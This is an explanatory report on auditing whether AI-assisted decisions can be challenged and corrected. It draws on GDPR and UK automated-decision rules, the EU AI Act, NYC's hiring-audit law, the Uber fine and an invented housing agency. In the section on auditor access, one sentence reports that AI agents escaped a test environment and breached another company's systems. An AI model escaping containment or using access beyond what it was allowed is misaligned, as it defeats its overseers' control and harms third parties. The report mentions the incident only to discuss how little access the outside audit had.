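# Auditing whether AI-assisted decisions can be contested and corrected

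## What it means for an AI-assisted decision to be challenged and corrected

An AI-assisted decision is one that an organisation makes about a person using the output of an AI system, whether or not a human takes the final step. Public agencies make such decisions about benefits, banks about loans, employers about job interviews, insurers about medical cover, and online platforms about who keeps an account. Some of these decisions are wrong. An auditor of contestability and correction examines whether staff catch the wrong decisions, whether the affected person (the person the decision is about) can challenge them, and whether the organisation then corrects them.

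The legal idea that people should be able to challenge decisions is older than AI. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the American doctrine of due process, and cites a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that the chance to be heard must fit the capacities and circumstances of the people who need it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) dates the European discussion about algorithms from the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 of the regulation includes a right to contest certain decisions that organisations make by purely automated means.

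### One decision, from the AI's output to the repair of the system

Suppose a tenant applies to a public agency for help with her rent, and a model recommends refusing her application. Landau and colleagues list inaccurate or biased training data, automated rules that do not match the law, and false or incomplete data about the individual as possible sources of error. They add that a probabilistic tool makes some errors even when everyone has done their work properly. Suppose that in this case the tenant's file still lists a part-time job she left in March.

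An officer then sees the recommendation on screen and decides whether to follow it. Departing from it is called an override. Somebody should notice the old job at this stage, but the officer may misread the recommendation, not check what it is based on, or check but lack the authority to depart from it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that intervening requires both enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Where staff are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm, the organisation has only an illusion of human control.

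The person then receives a letter about the decision. A model of the process by Lyons and colleagues, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises, separates notice of the decision, notice that the person may contest it, and the explanation. A letter can state a refusal clearly but leave out the right to appeal. It can also give "income above the limit" as the reason but omit the income figure, so the one person who would recognise a mistake in it cannot see it.

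The tenant now has to appeal, which means asking the agency to reconsider, either herself or through a representative. Landau and colleagues describe the obstacles for people on low incomes: they can't afford a lawyer, free legal services have very little capacity, the paperwork is confusing, and appealing takes hours away from work or caring for someone. Appeal statistics don't distinguish people who give up at this point from people who agreed with the refusal.

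If she does appeal, a reviewer may open the same file, see the same recommendation and wages, and confirm the result. Or the agency may have updated its model and be unable to establish what happened. Landau and colleagues therefore call reproducibility crucial. The same inputs must give the same output when the decision is challenged, which requires version control and thorough records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a test for the whole process described so far, which is whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, obtain a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

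If she wins, the agency still has to pay her for the missed months and delete the old job from its records. If it changes the decision but leaves the job in the database, her application next year will fail for the same reason, and any other department that relied on the refusal will keep treating her as ineligible.

That still doesn't explain why a job that ended in March was on file. If wage data arrive late for everybody, other tenants have the same error in their files, and most of them have probably not appealed. Someone has to report the problem from the appeals desk to whoever maintains the model, who may be several steps removed. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, observes that a model's developers are almost never the people who own it within the decision-making process. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor challenges because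 a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. But a low rate is not reassuring if people give up after getting the letter.

### Contesting a decision, as against explaining it or adapting to it

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision as wrong, make the organisation reconsider it, and get it changed if it is wrong. Recourse, by contrast, covers what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct.

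*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses a rejected loan applicant to distinguish recourse from contestation. In recourse, she accepts that she would not have repaid the loan. She pays off other debts, becomes someone who will repay, and applies again, so both the facts and the decision change. In contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid all along and that the bank has misjudged her, so only the decision needs to change. The difference is clearer in the paper's other example, a student whom a school accuses of cheating, because no one could offer recourse to a student who did not cheat.

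Huang and Grote add that recourse presupposes cooperation, since the person trusts the decision and the advice that comes with it. Contestation, they argue, is adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds an error that could damage trust in it or expose it to liability. Recourse and contestation also require different information. "One more internship would have got you an interview" helps a candidate plan. "You would have got an interview if you were white" gives the candidate nothing to work on, but is a strong reason to demand that the employer reconsider. An organisation that sends out tips for next time may therefore have done nothing for contestability, and if the decision was wrong, the tips are misleading because they imply that the candidate, rather than the organisation, needs to change.

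Explanation is a harder case because people usually need some explanation before they can object to a decision, but how much it helps them is disputed. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a rejected loan applicant who uses a standard tool to estimate how each input affects the result for cases near hers. She learns that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. That seems backwards, and it may well expose a fault in the model. But they prove that such a conflict with the applicant's intuition, even when her intuition is right, establishes only that the model is inaccurate for some cases near hers, as most models are. Her rejection could still be correct, so to overturn it she needs something else, such as proof that her file contains wrong data.

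Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about explanations, partly because they require less of them. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, and so trigger a review; it doesn't have to be enough to overturn the decision. They also assume full automation for simplicity, and concede that a human decision-maker complicates matters. An officer can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so the person affected may have to contest what the officer did as well as what the model produced.

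Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of wrong decision, those that misjudge the person and those that misjudge what the person's true data warrant. A bank that rejects everyone whose probability of repayment falls below some threshold will turn away a few people who would have repaid, even with perfect data and a perfect model. The bank has accepted that risk and can defend each of those rejections by its own rule, but it can't defend a rejection based on somebody else's debts.

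Alfrink and colleagues extend contestability much further, to the whole life of a system. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, they look for opportunities to object in the business case, design, training data, testing, and monitoring after launch. Huang and Grote disagree with this approach because it includes the question of whether to deploy the model at all, which requires different information from the question of whether a particular applicant got the right answer. The narrower sense, which concerns individual decisions, is the natural place to start for an auditor with a set of decided cases, and the repair stage leads into the wider one.

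### Trust, challenge and correction

An auditor can examine three things along this route, and everyday words for them mislead a little.

Trust here means appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and stress the difference between people's attitude to a system and how they use it. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or like it and never check it. The behaviour is what matters to the tenant. Staff over-rely when they accept wrong recommendations and under-rely when they reject correct ones, so no one can tell whether a high rate of agreement is good or bad without knowing how often the AI was right.

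*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people do not arrive at the right level of trust in an AI assistant by themselves. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. When they were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Reasoning questions differ from casework, and housing officers know their field better than the participants knew physics. But officers seldom learn whether a refusal was right, and participants who lacked such feedback failed to adjust their trust.

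A staff member can challenge a decision from inside the organisation by overriding the AI, and the affected person, or someone acting for them, can challenge it from outside by appealing. Correction means putting a wrong decision right for the person, in every record that used it, and for others affected by the same fault. By that definition, the tenant's back payment is only part of a correction. For overrides, appeals and corrections, an auditor can check that the organisation has a written procedure or test whether the procedure changes outcomes when it should.

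### Who audits, and what they can see

Internal auditors work for the organisation itself, under a mandate from its board, and usually have the best access. Under the edition of the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards that was replaced in 2024, each audit charter authorised access to records, personnel and physical properties, which here means case files and the officers who decided them. Testing whether safeguards work is also part of their job. The Institute's *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025) says they must reach a conclusion on how effective the processes they review are. Their weakness is independence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that they may share the blind spots of the teams they examine, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that outsiders rarely see their results.

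Public audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examine government from outside. Unrestricted access to information is one of their founding principles, but OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) reports that only 44% of them say they have timely, unconstrained and free access, down from 70% in 2017. They have begun to work on AI, though this work often does not focus on individual cases. For example, twelve offices, led by the State Comptroller of Israel, conducted a parallel audit of national preparedness from May 2024 to December 2025, using more than 92 questions.

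Regulators depend on their statutory powers. European data protection authorities can demand information and enter premises. Their joint board offers an auditing checklist (EDPB, 2024) under which the auditor inspects a system as implemented, including the stage where its output becomes a decision.

Outside firms and researchers can see only what the organisation or the law allows. Some laws now require outside audits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) mentions New York City's rule for automated hiring tools and the EU's yearly audits of the largest online platforms. *Access Denied* (2025) sorts auditors' access into levels, from black-box (inputs and outputs only) through grey-box to white-box (the model's inner workings), plus "outside-the-box" access to documents and internal evaluations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen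 and Ho, 2026) describes a case of very limited access, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the only outside investigation, three researchers had six days to answer seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Other resources are sometimes more useful to an auditor than more access to the model. In simulated fairness audits, Goyal and colleagues found that extra data and computing power improved the results more than access to the model's internals did. The simulations used small classifiers and did not include staff or an appeals process, so the finding applies only loosely here. Still, an auditor who wants to know why the tenant lost her rent support can probably do without the model's weights, but not without her file.

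*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems are integrated, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role.

### An invented agency

The agency that refused the tenant is invented, and so are its figures. It decides 40,000 applications for housing support a year. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each one, and an officer makes the final decision.

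| One year at the invented agency | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 40,000 |
| Approvals the AI recommends, all of which officers accept | 30,000 |
| Refusals the AI recommends | 10,000 |
| Recommended refusals that officers reverse | 200 |
| People who receive a refusal | 9,800 |
| Refused people who appeal | 490 |
| Appeals that succeed | 294 |

Officers override 2% of the recommended refusals, and 5% of refused people appeal. The original decision changes in 60% of decided appeals (the overturn rate).

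The table doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The agency's director might be pleased that officers sometimes disagree with the AI and that people who appeal have a good chance of winning. A tenants' lawyer would suspect from the 60% success rate on appeal that most refusals are wrong. If the people who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did, the agency wrongly refused 5,880 people and corrected the decision for 294 of them. If only people with strong cases appealed, the number of wrong refusals could be a small fraction of that.

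These figures don't show how many of the 9,310 people who never appealed should have had the money, or whether the 196 who lost their appeals deserved to lose. They also don't show whether the officers' 200 reversals went to the right applicants, or how many more decisions should have been reversed. It is unclear whether the agency has paid the 294 people who won, and whether anyone has checked what their cases had in common. The number of mistakes among the 30,000 approvals is also unknown, and those applicants have no reason to complain about them.

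## From checking that safeguards exist to testing that they work

In a procedural test, an auditor checks that a required step, document or role exists. The invented housing agency would do well in this test, because an officer signs every refusal, an appeals team handles complaints, and both have written instructions. In an effectiveness test, the auditor checks that the step changes outcomes when it should. How the agency would do in that test is unclear, because nobody knows how many of its refusals were wrong.

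### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long drawn a related distinction between a control's design and its operation. They first examine whether the control would prevent or catch the error if competent people with enough authority followed it as written. Then they examine whether people did follow it throughout the period under audit.

Suppose the agency requires officers to tick a box confirming that they have checked the applicant's income. If the screen shows a wage total but not the months it covers, the safeguard is badly designed, because even a conscientious officer will tick the box and miss the job that ended in March. The agency would fix this by changing the screen. If the screen does show the months but officers tick the box without looking, the problem is in how the safeguard operates, and the agency might fix it by giving officers fewer cases.

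A third possibility is that the officer performs the check, notices the old job, and follows the AI anyway. The control has operated as written, but the tenant still loses her rent support. An auditor who only confirms that the officer performed the check will miss this, so a test of operation has to include the result.

The accountancy body ICAEW gives internal auditors similar advice in *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), which treats an AI policy as a starting point rather than a control and tells auditors to test how staff use AI from day to day. ICAEW also reports that over 60% of organisations using AI have not clearly documented who is accountable for AI-driven decisions. Many organisations would therefore fail a procedural test, so it makes sense to run that test first. It takes little effort, and if it shows that there is no appeal route, auditors can skip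 testing how well appeals work.

### What the law requires, and from when

An auditor needs something to test against. It can be the organisation's own policy, but the law is harder for management to argue with.

In the EU, the central duty still comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them significantly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. An organisation that uses an exception must protect the person's rights, for example by letting them obtain human intervention. European guidance quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator,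 requires a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

Most organisations can put a human at the end of a process and claim that the decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that claim harder to defend in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

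The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change is not retroactive, so an auditor whose sample runs from January to March 2026 needs two sets of criteria.

The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now works as follows:

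- **Article 22A** defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- **Article 22B** restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. They need explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.
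- **Article 22C** requires four safeguards for significant solely automated decisions. The organisation must inform people about the decision, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- **Article 22D** allows a government minister to specify by regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

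The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, score credit or screen job applicants. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems, which must design them so that people can understand the output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. None of the three articles contains a right to have the decision reconsidered.

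Legislators postponed much of this in 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before December 2027 falls under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A European housing agency with an old system might therefore have more than three years left.

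It is harder to tell when Article 86 starts to apply. The delay that Orrick describes is to the high-risk obligations, and Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But the right only covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so an organisation could argue that it has little effect until the high-risk obligations apply. An auditor who wants to fail an organisation under Article 86 before December 2027 should first get legal advice on the amended text.

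The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Constitutional due process protects people whose benefits a government agency cuts off. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute wrong data in their credit files. These rules apply whether or not the organisation used AI.

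Rules specific to AI have been less stable. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, recount that a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. That combination is odd, since someone who doesn't know that a model was involved in a decision has little reason to question what went into the decision. Colorado replaced its AI Act, the best-known state law of its kind, in May 2026, so any checklist built on the old Act needs rewriting.

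Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework expressly creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets the notice has little recourse under it. They also cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Finding a duty in a memorandum therefore doesn't show an auditor that people receive notice or can appeal.

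### When a human's involvement counts

Refusing housing support is one of the UK regulator's examples of a decision with legal effect. Whether Article 22C protects the tenant therefore depends on what the officer did. If the officer really made the decision, Article 22C doesn't apply, although the ordinary rules on benefit appeals still do. If the officer only signed it, the decision was solely automated and the agency owes the tenant all four safeguards. And if the refusal drew partly on sensitive data, such as data about a disability, it may have been unlawful from the start under Article 22B.

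ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, contains five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
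5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says that the list is not exhaustive and that the person should apply it every time they make a decision about someone. Ad hoc spot checks are therefore not enough. If the agency let the AI send out refusals and a supervisor checked one in twenty, the other nineteen would be solely automated. (An auditor also looks at a sample, but to find out whether the control works. The sample doesn't replace the control.)

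The human must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved. Without one, the first and fifth criteria are nearly impossible for auditors to test.

The consultation on the updated guidance closed on 29 May 2026, but the ICO's *Technology* page of planned guidance still lists the update as in drafting, with publication due in "Winter 2026". A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also in preparation, and the regulator will take it into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). An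 auditor can use the five criteria now, but should cite them as a draft.

Organisations seem to be poor judges of whether they meet safeguard requirements. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concludes that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common this is across the economy. If anything, volunteers are likely to be more careful than average. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that some employers may class a tool as decision support when they are using it to make decisions.

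That makes surveys hard to interpret. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also infers that few organisations make solely automated decisions, because many of their systems keep some human involvement. But some involvement is not necessarily meaningful involvement, and the regulator's own work on recruitment is a reason not to accept organisations' labels without checking them.

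Auditors also can't tell from the agency's 2% override rate whether officers are meaningfully involved in decisions, since an officer who carefully reads fifty correct recommendations and accepts them all has been meaningfully involved in all fifty.

### Uber's automated suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. It was the second-largest GDPR penalty yet. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, took the complaints to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

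The authority objected to how Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. When its systems suspected fraud, Uber temporarily suspended the driver's account. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of the suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, a permanent one. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority also found that Uber had told them too little about the automation.

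Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's Reuters report, it said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

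The figure of 126 is of limited help to Uber because it covers one year and one reason for deactivation, whereas the authority's findings span five years and include temporary suspensions. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations is also not entirely clear. Sterling reports the company as saying it never automated them. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports it as saying it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did.

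An auditor could settle this from the logs, rather than from press statements, by checking who reviewed each of the 126 drivers' cases, when they did so, and which records they opened. If the first human action in the log comes after the deactivation, the policy on human review did not protect that driver. The auditor could check the claim of "usually brief" just as easily, using the times when Uber closed and reopened each account.

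The drivers have gained little so far. The decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### An audit law without a remedy

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool.

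However, Local Law 144 doesn't set a result at which a tool fails, so it allows an employer to publish an alarming ratio and keep using the tool. It also gives rejected candidates no right to make the employer review the decision. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research concluding that the law established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms. A candidate who suspects discrimination would presumably have to file a complaint or sue under ordinary discrimination law, with a table of group averages as evidence.

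Even the procedural part needed testing. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received hardly any complaints, and its review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department.

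Both methods are worth copying. Reviewing the same companies again showed what the department had missed, which interviews with the department could not have done. The test calls suggested that complaints may have been lacking because people who tried to complain ended up in the wrong place. Neither method could show whether an employer had wrongly rejected anybody, because the law doesn't require anyone to find that out.

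### Turning a duty into a criterion

Article 22C requires an organisation to "enable" people to contest a decision, but an auditor must make several choices before anyone can measure whether the organisation does so.

The auditor first has to decide which people to count. Looking only at the agency's 490 appeals would miss everyone who was unable to appeal, so the right group is all 9,800 people who received a refusal. The auditor then has to define failure so that it includes someone with a good case who couldn't find out where to send it, but not someone who read the letter, agreed with it and did nothing. The next decision is what evidence would tell these people apart, which here probably means asking them. Finally, the auditor has to decide how many failures are too many. It is best to agree that number with the organisation before anyone sees the results, when there is less temptation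 to adjust it.

Internal policies also need to be made testable. An auditor can't test whether "officers give due consideration to each recommendation" until someone specifies which records an officer would have opened when giving due consideration.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, gives much of the detail on the UK duties. Information about a decision must concern that particular decision, so repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. For a loan, a person might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The tenant would need similar information, and a letter listing her wages by month would probably have let her spot the mistake. Reviewers need all the data the system used and must also consider any new evidence the person sends. The organisation must respond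 within one month. It can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must explain why within the first month.

The table applies these duties to the agency, on the cautious assumption that its officers' involvement may turn out not to be meaningful.

| Duty | Procedural question | Effectiveness question | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
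| Meaningful human involvement (Article 22A) | Does an officer with authority to change the result review every refusal before it takes effect? | Do officers reverse the refusals that the AI wrongly recommends? | Case logs; fresh decisions on a sample of cases | A recorded review in every sampled case; officers reverse at least 80% of wrong refusals |
| Information about the decision (Article 22C) | Does every letter give reasons and explain how to challenge them? | Can a reader find a wrong fact in the letter and say what to do next? | Real letters; tests with people like the applicants | 90% of readers manage both |
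| Representations (Article 22C) | Can people send in new evidence? | Does good new evidence change the result? | Appeal files that contain new documents | The result fits the new evidence in 95% of files |
| Human intervention (Article 22C) | Does a trained person with authority review each challenge? | Does that person reach the right result? | Fresh decisions on appeals, both won and lost | The same result in 90% of appeals |
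| Contesting the decision (Article 22C) | Is there an appeal route with a deadline for answers? | Do people with good cases get through it, and in time? | Dates of requests and answers; interviews with people who did not appeal | Every answer within the legal limit; the route puts off no more than 10% of people with good cases |
| Monitoring the outcomes of reviews (draft guidance) | Does someone receive figures on successful challenges? | Does the agency find the cause and fix it for everyone? | Causes of the 294 successful appeals, followed into the system and other people's files | A fix and a search for others within three months, for any cause behind ten or more successful appeals |

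Some of these pass marks are set by law, or nearly so. The time limit applies to every case, so meeting it 99% of the time is still a failure, although a small one. Every decision also needs a recorded human review, because under the draft guidance a decision no human reviewed counts as solely automated.

The other marks are judgements, and another auditor could reasonably choose different ones. No statute sets the 80% mark, for example. It allows 200 of every 1,000 wrong refusals the AI recommends to get past the officers, and the agency should be able to explain why it finds this acceptable. It would have a decent explanation if appeals caught most of those 200, but they probably don't, since only 5% of refused people appeal. Averaging the rows into one score would be a mistake, because clear letters don't make up for officers who catch no wrong refusals.

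### Individual challenge or system-wide regulation

Five of the table's six rows concern a single person's case. Many people who work on AI regulation think this is the wrong focus. American proposals in particular have favoured system-wide measures, such as impact assessments and audits, over an individual right to contest, while the GDPR contains both.

One objection to relying on individual challenges is that they take time and knowledge, so they help people who have both and would leave the agency's 9,310 silent refusals unchanged. Reviewers may also trust the machine over the person challenging it, and proper hearings could use up the money the organisation bought the system to save. Some faults can't be seen in a single case. A rejected candidate can't see that a tool selects women half as often as men, but auditors under Local Law 144 can. System-wide regulation can catch such a fault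 before the tool rejects anybody.

Defenders of individual challenge reply that a system that works well on average can still be wrong about a particular person. An audit of the agency's model might well reveal that wage data arrive late for everybody, but it would be much less likely to reveal that one applicant's file contains a stranger's debts, which that applicant would notice immediately. Defenders also argue from the rule of law that a person who loses her rent support is owed an answer about her own case, whatever the error rate. New York's law illustrates the risk of leaving out individual challenge, since candidates got statistics but no way to use them.

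The objection about cost is weaker than it sounds, at least for simple disputes. Since the 1970s, American credit card holders have had a statutory right to dispute a billing error in writing, and the card company must investigate and answer within a fixed period. This has remained workable even with millions of transactions a day. The comparison is limited, though, because a billing error is easier to establish than a wrong prediction about whether someone will repay a loan.

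Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether errors shared by many people matter more than errors in a single file. An auditor doesn't have to choose, but should check whether errors found in individual cases prompt a search for the same errors across the system. Uber's drivers complained together through an association, and a regulator eventually examined the whole practice, though it took two regulators and six years. This ought to be quicker within a single organisation. The ICO's draft asks for this by telling organisations to analyse the outcomes of reviews. At the agency, where 60% of decided appeals succeed, the auditor should find out whether anyone has looked for the same out-of-date wages in the files of people who never appealed.

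## Tracing decisions, choosing cases and deciding them again

To learn how many of the housing agency's refusals were wrong, an auditor has to decide a sample of them again. That sample can only include decisions the auditor knows about, and organisations often overlook some of the decisions they make.

### Finding every point at which people lose out

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) contacted 37 employers for its work on recruitment. Most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 probably were, according to the *Introduction* to its findings.

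ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of how an employer can miss this. A tool ranks candidates by colour, and the manager may look at some of the amber candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of the red ones. The colour therefore decides the outcome for red candidates, although the employer probably sees the manager's click as the decision and the colours as a way to sort applications. An audit that starts from the shortlist will miss the candidates marked red.

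To find steps like this, an auditor can follow everyone who entered the process in one month until each has a result, and count how many enter and leave each step. Wherever the number drops, something has sorted people, whatever the organisation calls it. Some people stay in the process but get less from it, so the auditor also compares how long people wait and how much they receive.

The housing agency's 40,000 applications include only those that reached a decision. If the agency's website has an eligibility checker, the people it discourages from applying are not counted. A fraud flag may send others to a slower queue, where they fall behind with the rent while they wait. Some may be approved for less money than they are due. None of these people is among the 9,800 with a refusal letter.

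The official flowchart is a poor guide to how decisions are made because, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, daily practice tends to differ from the documented workflow. It is safer to map the process from system logs and by watching staff work.

A fault can also remove a human check that everyone believes is in place. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS), describes a case at a health insurer. Staff were supposed to check claims by hand if the provider had several taxpayer numbers, but the insurer had programmed its system incorrectly, so these claims never reached them. The system chose the wrong number for a physical therapy claim, treated the provider as outside the insurer's network, and denied the claim. The insurer discovered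 the error only after the Inspector General asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

Even when the routing works as designed, small configuration changes can alter which cases a human sees. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning. The configurations were about equally accurate, matching human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, but 24.3% of the questions were assigned different topics depending on the configuration.

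Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends an output to a human if the model's score for it is below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. Under the default configuration, it flagged 36.0%. The remaining outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for the whole set, so the flagged outputs were less accurate. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged 0.9% and barely improved accuracy.

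Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the score. Yorke used the highest probability of any topic code at one position in the output, and when the model reasons first, that position can come before the final answer. The experiment also had no reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught. But an organisation whose policy is to have a human look at uncertain cases could easily extract its scores in the same way. An auditor should therefore ask what share of cases went to a human each month, and compare it with the dates of any changes to the model, the prompt or the threshold. The auditor's sample should also include cases that the rule did not send to a human.

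### What a record has to contain

Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records others would need to assess both a single decision and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Their framework covers commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards.

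An auditor examining one refusal mostly needs records of how the agency made that decision. The other records become useful when several cases share a cause. For example, if wage data arrive late for everybody, the reason may be in the contract with the supplier.

The table lists what the record of a single decision needs.

| Field | What it should contain | What nobody can establish without it |
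|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The data about the person that the model used | Whether the data or the model was at fault |
| Model version | The model, prompt, settings and thresholds in force that day | Whether the same inputs still give the same output |
| Output | The recommendation, any score, and any flag or queue | Whether the officer followed the AI |
| What the reviewer saw | The screen, or enough to reconstruct it | Whether the officer overlooked a fact or the screen hid it |
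| Time | When the officer opened the file, when they decided, and when the decision took effect | Whether the review came first |
| Action | Who accepted or overrode the output, and which documents they opened | Whether a human reviewed the case at all |
| Reason | The officer's grounds, written at the time | Whether the officer weighed the relevant facts |
| Notice | The letter as sent, and the date | What the person knew, and when the time for appealing began |
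| Appeal | The request, any new evidence, and who considered it | Whether anyone reconsidered the case |
| Outcome | The final result, payments, and changes to other records | Whether a correction reached the person |

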